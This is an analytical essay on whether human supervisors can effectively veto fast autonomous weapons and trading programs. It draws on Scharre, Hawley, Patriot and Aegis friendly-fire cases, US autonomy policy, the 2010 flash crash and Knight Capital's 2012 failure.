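# Machine speed and the human veto over autonomous systems

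## How can a human veto exist on paper and not in practice?

When a human supervises an autonomous system, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can veto its actions by stopping it. Navies and armies supervise guns and missiles that shoot down incoming rockets in this way. Drivers of automated cars have a similar role when they take back the wheel, as do staff at trading firms who can switch off a program that buys and sells shares. Critics of this arrangement argue that the veto exists only on paper once the machine acts faster than a person can notice a mistake, understand it and intervene.

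Much of the debate draws on Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). Scharre was a sniper in Afghanistan and later a civilian analyst in the Pentagon, where he led the group that drafted the American policy on autonomy in weapons. From 2014 he ran a project on the ethics of autonomy at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He observes that computers are faster than people and better at narrow tasks but understand context poorly, and that some decisions in war depend on context. He accepts that autonomous weapons might spare civilians. But he thinks battlefield pressure could push militaries to remove people from decisions that people ought to make, and he asks whether automated forces could accidentally start a "flash war", the military equivalent of a sudden stock-market crash. In his view, governments, engineers and lawyers can still decide how far autonomy goes.

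### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on the subject classify systems by a person's place in the machine's loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a person **in the loop**, the system acts only after someone approves. The Predator drone, which a crew controls remotely, works this way. With a person **on the loop**, the system acts by itself unless a supervisor stops it. Scharre counted more than thirty nations with defensive weapons of this kind, which protect ships and bases against salvoes of rockets and missiles. With people **out of the loop**, nobody can stop the system in time, or at all. Scharre's example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches a wide area for enemy radars and, when it finds one, destroys it without anyone's approval.

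The first two positions, in the loop and on the loop, differ when the person is slow to respond. Suppose an operator looks away for ten seconds. A weapon with the operator in the loop does not fire without approval, but one with the operator on the loop proceeds unless stopped, so its action is finished by the time the operator looks back.

A weapon system can hold fire until a person approves, or fire unless a person vetoes the shot. Neither default is safe in general. If a crew must approve every shot, their ship may sink before they decide. Navies therefore use the second default, with people "on the loop", where failing to fire is the worse mistake. But a supervisor who reacts too slowly then can't prevent a wrong shot.

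Scharre writes that these defensive weapons exist for engagements too fast for humans to respond to, yet he also writes that humans supervise them and can intervene if necessary. Both statements can be true if the veto applies to a series of shots rather than to each one. A supervisor may be unable to stop the first interceptor but still have time to switch the system off before it launches the fifth. So when an official promises that a person can intervene, it matters whether the promise covers a single action or a series of them.

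### The timing condition

The argument about speed works best as a condition that a given system either meets or fails:

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(stop) < *W*

*W* is the **intervention window**, the time between the first sign that an action may be wrong and the last moment at which anyone can stop it. The four terms on the left are the times needed for the supervisor to see the sign, work out what it means, choose a response, and get the order to the machine and have it take effect. If they add up to more than *W*, the supervisor has a **nominal veto**, meaning the right to stop the system but not enough time to do so.

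The window for a veto opens only when there is something for a person to notice, so a very fast system with an early warning sign can leave a wide window, while a slow one with no sign leaves none. If a targeting system labels an airliner as hostile and the screen shows nothing odd, the supervisor has nothing to react to until it is too late, however slow the engagement. The times on the left are averages over people and nights. A crew whose median response exactly equals the window will miss it half the time, so a designer who wants a dependable veto has to plan for the slow responses and leave a margin.

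A second condition is that the supervisor has time for every case that needs a decision. If the window *W* is ten seconds and each case takes the supervisor six seconds (illustrative figures), there is time for one doubtful engagement. If two begin together and the supervisor takes them in turn, the second veto arrives after twelve seconds, two seconds too late. In general, the supervisor can handle *k* simultaneous cases only if *k* times the handling time is less than *W*. If new cases keep arriving faster than one every six seconds, the backlog keeps growing. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) treats responsibility for many systems running in parallel as a separate difficulty from responsibility for systems that outpace human thought.

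At Camp Roberts in California, Scharre watched researchers from the Naval Postgraduate School fly two swarms of ten drones against each other in a mock dogfight with simulated shots. Each swarm had a human commander, who chose one of four behaviours (wait, follow, attack or land) and clicked a button to start it. The swarms closed within seconds, and their icons overlapped on the commander's screen. Duane Davis, who had designed the algorithms, could only sometimes tell which drones were chasing which. A commander could order the whole swarm to land but could not veto one drone's shot at another. A single stop button for the whole swarm gets around the second condition, but it stops the good engagements along with the bad one, and a commander under attack will hesitate to press it.

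### A veto with time to work: Petrov in 1983

The standard example of human judgement correcting a machine is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker outside Moscow on 26 September 1983. He was monitoring Oko, a new satellite system for detecting American missile launches. In Scharre's account, the system reported one launch just after midnight and then four more, at its highest level of confidence. Petrov hesitated because he thought a real surprise attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called the operators of the ground-based radars, who had detected nothing. He still put the odds of a real attack at about even, but he told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off cloud tops had set off the alarm.

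Petrov had only minutes to judge a warning of nuclear attack, but that is far longer than missile defence allows. He also had a source of information that did not depend on the satellites, and his word counted because reporting launches up the chain of command was his job. With only ten seconds, that second source and his authority would have lost most of their value. He would have had no time to use the telephone, and only a flashing screen and his own unease to go on.

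But Petrov was judging a warning, not supervising an automatic weapon. A Soviet launch still required a decision by people above him, so no missiles would launch while he hesitated. His position was much closer to in the loop than on it, and his story is weak evidence about whether a supervisor can halt a machine that is already acting. The even odds also show that a person with enough time to judge may still judge wrongly.

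### How quickly can a person take in a scene?

Most of the figures cited for the first two terms of the condition, noticing and understanding, come from studies of how drivers resume control from automated vehicles. According to *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an essay by the American AI policy advocacy group ARI, these studies show that people with less than roughly three seconds cannot build even minimally effective awareness of a situation. Awareness improves up to about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less and less. ARI uses the figures to argue for a compulsory minimum delay before lethal action.

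The essay doesn't give sample sizes, describe the traffic scenes or explain how the researchers measured awareness. These details matter because, for example, a test of whether drivers can recall the cars around them may give a different threshold from a test of whether they brake in time. So the figures of three and seven seconds are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

Like a weapons operator, a driver who has been letting a machine do the work may suddenly have to grasp a scene that is already moving. ARI calls driving a close civilian analogue and concedes that research on the military case itself is limited. Most of the differences seem to make the weapons operator's task harder. A driver looks through a windscreen at a familiar kind of scene. An operator often looks at symbols produced by the same system whose judgment is in doubt, and must work out what an object is and what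 its crew intends, possibly while an enemy is trying to deceive the sensors. But a crew at battle stations has drilled for the moment and is probably more alert than a motorist whose car has been driving itself for an hour. On balance, three seconds looks optimistic for identifying an unknown aircraft, though this is an inference from the nature of the tasks and no experiment has settled it. The figures also cover only the time needed to become aware of the situation, and the operator needs more time to decide what to do and stop the system.

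Militaries can answer this problem with training. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, agrees that training helps in some cases. Fighter pilots practise swift and precise responses, and soldiers can rehearse some ethical choices until they make them quickly. But Devitt argues that practice cannot speed up slow, reflective reasoning, such as Petrov's when he asked himself why anyone would attack with five missiles. If she is right, a well-drilled crew can decide within a short window in the cases it has rehearsed but will fail in unfamiliar ones, where a human veto matters most.

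### Why a military might accept a nominal veto

A human veto can fail in practice during defence against missile salvoes, because waiting for approval may mean being hit. Scharre lists other pressures towards taking people out of the decision: computers are faster, jamming can cut the link between a weapon and its controller, and a government may build autonomous weapons simply because it fears that others will. One of his chapters is subtitled "An Arms Race in Speed".

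Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, asked about rivals who field what he called Terminators. If these turn out to be "able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad," he said, "how would we respond?" He was raising the possibility that the faster side could beat the one that decides better, in which case a country could not keep its people in charge and wait for the reckless side to lose. A side that takes six seconds to approve a shot may be destroyed before it can benefit from choosing well. So it removes the approval step, its rival cuts time elsewhere, and after a few rounds both have less time to decide and neither has gained an advantage.

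The strength of this pressure depends on whether fast, bad decisions win, a question Work raised but did not answer. They may well win when the task is shooting down rockets, since the target is obvious and hesitation is fatal. In a crowded airspace, a system that fires quickly at the wrong aircraft wastes missiles and kills its own side's pilots. But the fear of losing to faster decisions can drive purchases whether or not it is well founded, and the industry uses that fear to sell its products. Devitt reports that defence companies now advocate "kill chain acceleration", which means moving ever faster from detection to attack and bypassing the limits of human thought. Devitt also quotes the start-up Anduril's promise that its software lets people in uniform "move with machine speed".

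### Losing the veto without any help from speed

A supervisor can fail to stop a machine for reasons that have little to do with speed, and these failures need different remedies. A rough test of whether speed was the problem is to ask whether the supervisor would have stopped the machine with much more time.

A human veto can also fail because the supervisor stops paying attention. Devitt points out that very slow systems, such as an unmanned vessel crossing deep ocean at a few knots, prevent effective supervision because almost nothing happens and the mind wanders. Giving the supervisor twice as long would make the inattention worse.

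**Automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, is a harder case. A supervisor who trusts the screen completely will let a wrong engagement run for a minute as readily as for five seconds. Speed still matters, since ARI describes the bias as growing stronger when decision times shrink. Its essay opens with an invented naval officer whose approval is needed for a strike on a fast boat that the targeting system rates at 94 per cent confidence. She has time to read the number but not to ask what the other six per cent contains, so she approves. She is formally in the loop, and if she had delayed, no strike should have happened. That safe default did not help because she approved quickly under pressure. More time would help an officer like her only if she used it to check.

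Sometimes people give up the veto at launch. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack about two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which ten drones came down on a field and killed at least two combatants. They were probably the first people killed by fully autonomous drones. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Forensic analysis found that it was flying with no link to an operator.

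In both cases, humans were out of the loop because the drones had no link to their operators, who could not have stopped them however slowly they flew. Any human judgement that went into these attacks came before take-off.

### What the American rule requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets out US policy on autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version appears to be still in force in December 2026. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defence 90 days to update the Directive and ordered a review every year after that. The 2023 version was still on *DoW Issuances*, the official list of the renamed Department of War, in mid-August, and no replacement has come to light since the deadline passed in early September. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to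 the secretary to ask what would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or restricted the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement (Gallego 2026).

The Directive's categories roughly match the loop positions. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) equates this with "human in the loop", but the match is inexact because the machine may choose when to fire. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human input. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning that their design lets operators step in and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is the on-the-loop case. The definition implies that operators have time to intervene but doesn't specify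 how much. It also allows some damage before the operator acts, so a weapon could meet the definition even if the operator could stop only later shots and not the first.

For all these weapons, the Department of Defense requires realistic testing, trained operators, controls those operators can readily understand, clear feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must also keep its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or seek further input. These rules are sensible, and several would shorten the left-hand side of the timing condition, but none requires anyone to show that the left-hand side is smaller than the right.

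The Directive requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "operating state", but not this phrase. The Directive does not settle whether the judgement must concern each engagement or may lie in the decision to deploy the weapon, or how much information and time the person needs. ARI argues that at high speed an operator who only scanned a recommendation could satisfy the rule, and so could a system that acts without human approval. The second conclusion is consistent with the Directive's definitions. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, says the mistaken belief that the Directive bans certain kinds of weapon is widespread, even inside the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed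 little about which weapons have gone through its review, so outsiders cannot easily learn how officials interpret the phrase in practice.

That review is the Directive's strongest check. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the requirement for urgent military need. But the Directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, and the Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they target objects and not people. This exemption has a clear military logic, and ordinary testing and acquisition rules still apply. However, it allows weapons similar to Patriot and Aegis to be fielded without senior officials having to ask whether a supervisor, who may have only seconds,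 has enough time to intervene.

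## How much time do missile-defence crews have to stop a shot?

A crew may have from a fraction of a second to a couple of minutes to stop a shot, depending on the weapon. Active protection systems, which sit on tanks and other vehicles and shoot down incoming rockets at close range, allow the least time. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 250 metres per second (illustrative figures) arrives in 0.4 seconds, so the system must react within milliseconds. A person needs about a fifth of a second just to press a button when a light comes on. The crew can switch the system off before or after a fight, but they take no part in the decision to fire each shot.

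C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) is a rapid-firing gun that protects bases by shooting down incoming shells and rockets. A person still approves its shots, but does so within seconds. An approval that quick can be useful if the question is narrow enough, such as whether a friendly aircraft is in the line of fire.

The Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles, can go from spotting a target to firing in as little as nine seconds. A whole attack may last longer. In June 2025 Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Patriot crew expected to have about "120 seconds to either succeed or fail", according to TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid*.

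Scharre timed a crew on a simulator of Aegis, the system that controls the radars and missiles of more than eighty American warships. Working manually, the sailors identified a threat and launched a missile in well under a minute. When the computer did part of the work, they took less than half as long. In fully automatic mode, the missile launched after a few seconds. On both Aegis and Patriot, a person can also abort an interceptor in flight.

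### A worked example

Suppose a radar first detects a missile 27 kilometres away and the defenders must stop it before it comes within 3 kilometres (these figures are again illustrative). The missile covers those 24 kilometres in 80 seconds at 300 metres per second, or in about 27 seconds at 900. If eight missiles arrive together and a supervisor judges them one by one, the supervisor has 10 seconds for each in the slow case and 3.3 in the fast one. If the three-second threshold from the driving studies is roughly right, 3.3 seconds leaves almost no time to decide and act.

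The supervisor may instead treat the salvo as a single case and have the full 80 or 27 seconds to decide. But with one veto over all eight, like the stop button for a drone swarm, the supervisor can't spare an airliner and still shoot down the other seven if they are missiles.

These are the times available for shooting a missile down, but crews usually have less time to stop a mistaken shot, because an automatic system doesn't wait until the last moment to fire. If it launches nine seconds after detection and its interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, the interceptor meets the slower target about 28 seconds after detection and the faster one after about 19. Against the slower target, the defence had 80 seconds to shoot, but a supervisor has about 28 seconds to stop the shot if the interceptor can be aborted in flight, and nine if it can't.

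### Patriot's two modes

Patriot needs the operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode (human in the loop), but in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it (human on the loop). Crews can choose a different mode for each type of threat.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He thinks Safeguard's logic suited its mission, since it would have fired only in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where misidentification is much more likely, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

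When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because engaging a ballistic missile requires too many steps in too little time for a person to take part in each one. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. None ended in a shootdown, and after the war the Army trusted automatic mode more than he thought it deserved.

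### The Tornado

In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery was guarding coalition bases in Kuwait with outdated equipment that could not connect to its battalion's network, so the crew had only a radio. A British Tornado jet was descending towards a nearby air base. Its IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, which identifies an aircraft as friendly, was not working, for reasons that remain unclear. The battery could not have read the signal anyway, because nobody had loaded the codes into its computer.

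The computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew's screen showed an enemy missile coming at them. The officer in charge, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training, radioed other Patriot units to ask whether they saw it too. None did, but their radars may not have been positioned to detect it. With seconds to decide, the crew fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

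In Scharre's account, a person decided to shoot, so the mistake was approving the shot, not failing to veto it. More time would probably have saved the Tornado, since the crew could have checked with others or watched it land. But a crew that believes a missile is seconds from hitting its radar cannot wait. Even in those few seconds, it might have helped the crew to know that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Operational tests had already shown this fault, but the Army had neither fixed it nor taught crews about it.

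### How the standby brake failed

After the Tornado shootdown, the Army ordered crews to use semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles. Units also kept their launchers on standby, so that the system could track targets but not fire. Commanders apparently wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before any engagement. Firing at an anti-radiation missile now took two human actions, readying the launchers and authorising the shot. Batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so readying the launchers was enough to fire at one.

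On 2 April a Patriot unit on the road to Baghdad detected a false ballistic missile track. The batteries were strung out along the highway instead of spread over an area, and interference between their radars had probably created the track. The tactical director, who controlled the batteries from battalion level, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or had forgotten that the battery receiving the order was in automatic mode.

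Two interceptors launched at once. Near the end of their flight they switched on their own seekers, which found no missile but locked onto a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The jet's IFF was working, and the Patriot's radar had correctly shown it as an aircraft. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, saw the missiles, reported them by radio and tried to evade them, but they killed him seconds later.

The standby measure created a pause, since nothing could fire until a person acted. It failed because the person who gave the order to end the pause did not realise that it would also release the shot. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight, because the crew thought they were shooting at a real missile. Even a director surprised by the launch could intervene only while the interceptors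 were in flight. That left almost no time to correct the misunderstanding, although speed had not caused it.

An order can go wrong in this way even without an automatic mode. In October 1992, during an exercise on the carrier USS Saratoga, an officer gave a firing order that the operators took to be real. According to Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*, more than a minute passed between the order and the launch of two missiles. One operator announced that he was preparing to fire, and nobody stopped him.

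After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The rule restored human control over each launch, but ballistic missiles often arrive before a crew can ask for permission. Hawley thinks the rule effectively removed Patriot from the war, and did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

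### Hawley's diagnosis

Hawley, who led the Army's effort to learn from the two shootdowns, blames poor vigilance, inadequate training and too much trust in the system. The commanding general at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, had described the vigilance problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When that minute comes, a crew whose attention has drifted needs time to work out what is happening. The Army had also cut its crews' training and experience after 1991, and it taught rote drills for a job that required judgement. Investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question", an example of automation bias. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control.

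Hawley had set out much of this argument in an unpublished paper in 1992, eleven years before the shootdowns. A senior warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. That is impressive, but it is Hawley's own recollection, and he admits that his field can predict the kind of error much better than when or how often it will happen. His stronger evidence is that similar errors recurred in later Patriot tests, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

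In 2003, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that Iraq fired at coalition forces and shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in that phase of the war, with more than sixty Patriot units deployed, so there were many chances for even a very rare fault to kill someone.

Bode and Watts (2021) give more weight to speed in *Meaning-less Human Control*. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and concluded that human control had become meaningless in some situations because of the systems' speed, the complexity of their tasks and the demands on operators. They want operators to understand how the system picks targets, know the situation around them and be able to question the machine's choice. They write that training is necessary for this but won't solve every problem. Hawley would mostly agree, since he thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise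 a complex automated system reliably.

If speed were the only problem, good crews would do no better than poor ones in the same few seconds, and crews with more time would rarely shoot the wrong target. If Hawley is right, preparation should help even when crews have only seconds to act, and crews with more time should still make errors.

Boredom may matter less in a long war. According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts*, the Army command responsible for air defence in the Middle East brought down more than 1,200 missiles and drones over 14 months of conflict with Iran. Its senior warrant officer, Noel Del Real, said that soldiers become highly vigilant once they accept that they are targets. But being alert would not have helped the crew that fired on the Tornado to see that their screen was wrong.

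Hawley also warns against trusting the system too little. In a mass attack, operators who supervise "too closely on-the-loop" may be overwhelmed, and the defence then fails. He does not oppose automatic fire against large numbers of ballistic missiles. In the worked example, a crew that insists on judging all eight missiles has 3.3 seconds for each, so it is likely to let some through.

### How Aegis crews use automatic fire

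Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre when Scharre visited, said manual control works well against one or two missiles. But he said a watch of ten or twelve people can miss something when they are also directing fighters and fighting off patrol boats.

Aegis has four settings. Manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM keep a person in the loop. Auto-Special puts the crew on the loop, and the ship fires at anything that meets its criteria. The crew write these criteria, which the Navy calls doctrine, months before a deployment and adapt them to the region and the expected threats. Only the captain, or someone the captain has authorised in writing, may activate them. Galluch had eighteen years' experience when he took command of his own ship, far more than the lieutenant in Kuwait had.

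The crew also have a fire inhibit switch, which keeps voltage from reaching the weapons until an officer inserts a key and turns it from red to green. When they arrive in a region, crews run their doctrine with the switch set to red to see whether anything there would trigger a shot. In the Auto-Special demonstration, the tactical action officer turned the key to green, the missile launched, and the officer immediately turned the key back to red. For a final shot, Galluch had the sailors abort the missile in flight.

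The key works much like Patriot's standby setting, in that the computer is ready to fire and one human action releases the shot. At the training centre everyone knew that turning the key would launch a missile, while the tactical director in Iraq did not know what "ready" would do. This supports Hawley, because similar controls at similar speeds gave different results depending on what the people understood. But the demonstration was a rehearsed exercise against simulated targets and doesn't show how the same sailors would cope with a confusing night in combat.

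The Navy's safety record may partly reflect how rarely crews use automatic fire, rather than how well they supervise it. Scharre noted in 2018 that Aegis ships had gone nearly thirty years without another disaster like that of the USS Vincennes, but Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active.

### Errors with minutes to spare

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when two aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both military and civilian traffic. One was an F-14 fighter, which turned away. The other was Iran Air Flight 655, which flew its normal route towards the ship and broadcast a civilian identification signal. The crew confused the two radar tracks. They had time to send several warnings on military and civilian frequencies, and they took the lack of reply as a sign of hostility.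 The captain ordered them to fire, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

The crew of the Vincennes had minutes to decide whether to fire, and a person made the decision. The gun battle took up much of the crew's attention, though, so they had less usable time than that. Scharre thinks more automation might have helped, because a system following well-written doctrine would not have fired at an aircraft on a commercial route with a civilian signal. That seems right for this case, but only if whoever wrote the doctrine had foreseen the situation.

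The next similar incident, after a long gap, came just before midnight Greenwich time on 21 December 2024. The USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, was defending the carrier Harry S. Truman against Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea. It fired at two of the carrier's own F/A-18s as they came in to land. The first jet's crew ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

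The causes of the shootdown had been building for weeks, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The cruiser's IFF was unreliable, and its data link with other ships and aircraft kept failing. Observers on board believed all friendly aircraft had landed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was faulty, and that the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group. The crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and crew members who did not challenge one another forcefully enough.

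Investigators judged the captain's decision to shoot wrong on the information available to him, and the Navy had already removed him from command. So the first failure was in identification, and a person then approved the shot. Time mattered in the next minute. A voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", but both missiles left between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., and the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The veto over the second shot was nominal, mainly because the command was confused and took minutes to act when it had about one.

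Two cases from 2026 also seem to involve identification, although investigators appear not to have published a full explanation of either. In March, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during Iranian air attacks. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, but later press reports blamed the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Both types of aircraft carry IFF, and the main open question in The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) is why the pilot did not identify the F-15Es before firing. On 4 December, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what the US military called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Neither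 account states how long the shooter had or describes any role for automation, so neither case is yet evidence for or against the speed explanation.

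## Could a "flash war" happen the way the 2010 flash crash did?

A local clash between automated forces could plausibly run out of control as the stock market did in 2010. A whole war is much less likely to escalate that way, because missiles and ships take time to travel. Scharre's "flash war" would start with a mistake like those of the Patriot crews in 2003. The Patriots hit friendly aircraft, so nobody fired back. If the mistake hit an enemy, the enemy's machines might return fire at once, and the first side's machines might fire again, before anyone could stop them.

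### How the crash worked

On 6 May 2010 traders were nervous about European government debt, and by early afternoon many had withdrawn their offers to buy. At 2:32 p.m. New York time Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager, began selling 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the firm was selling them to protect its shareholdings against a fall.

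The firm used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. For an earlier sale of this size, it had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This sale took 20 minutes, according to the regulators' report, which Marron (2010) quotes in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*.

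The 9 per cent rule was weak because volume measures how often contracts change hands, not how many people want to keep them. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them. Each resale added to the volume, so the program following the rule sold faster.

A simplified model shows when this becomes dangerous. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *n* times within the minute, counting the first sale. That adds *n* to the volume, so the program sells 0.09*n* more contracts in the next minute. If *n* is 1, the effect fades, because 100 sales lead to nine more and then to fewer than one. If *n* is more than about 11, each sale leads to more than one further sale, so sales grow every minute.

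By 2:44 the price had fallen about 3 per cent. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* recounts that in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent. Offers to buy had shrunk from $6 billion that morning to $58 million.

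At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the rule took effect when a cascade of standing orders would have carried the price outside a band of six index points. During the halt traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. An auction then set a new starting price. Prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini had almost returned to its earlier price.

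Nobody decided to call this halt, and it was probably too short for most people to think about what was happening, since a driver can need that long just to understand a traffic scene. Its main effect was probably to give programs time to reset and new orders time to arrive. Waddell & Reed's program kept selling until 2:51 as the market rose.

Meanwhile, trouble had spread to individual shares. Some firms' systems had automatically stopped trading, and their staff had to work out whether the prices were bad data or a sign of a catastrophe. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but so many withdrew together that some shares had almost no buyers. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within four minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from normal, but let many other bad trades stand.

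### The dispute over causes

A report published on 30 September 2010 by staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), blamed the crash on a large, badly designed sale in a thin market and the way other programs reacted to it. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) responded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

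The Chicago exchange, in a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume during the sale. Neither figure rules out the sale as a cause of the crash. Waddell & Reed had set the program to sell at 9 per cent of volume, so the rising volume contributed to the problem by making it sell faster.

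Kirilenko and colleagues examined the E-mini trades of every account on the day of the crash and the three days before. High-frequency traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. They and the other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. An earlier version of their paper concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made the volatility worse. This result is troubling for anyone worried about a flash war, because it means that programs can behave as they normally do and still produce a disaster together, one that testing each program alone might not have revealed.

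Nanex, a company that sells market data, disputed the regulators' account and argued that the large seller had never placed orders that would trade immediately. Two economists, Menkveld and Yueshen, found that half of the seller's orders were of that kind.

American prosecutors later accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to "spoofing", which means trying to move the price by placing orders one intends to cancel. In *The Flash Crash* (2016), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin reconstructed the full list of orders millisecond by millisecond. They found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices. They thought it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and found the regulators' explanation consistent with the data.

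Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund were arriving as much as 90 seconds late. The market began to recover shortly after the five-second halt, but also just after the reporting system started to label these trades as delayed. So the halt may not have been the only cause of the recovery. They call this finding preliminary, but it matters here because the halt is the best-known evidence that an automatic brake can stop a runaway interaction between machines.

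### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Many firms' programs took part in the 2010 crash, but a single faulty system caused the losses at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure.

A technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that ended the function's orders once they were filled, and had not retested the function. The new code reused the switch that turned the old function on, so when the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

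Nobody could have vetoed each order, but anyone able to disconnect the system had 45 minutes to limit the damage. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit that no automatic control enforced. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from.

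Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, and its technicians searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old function there too.

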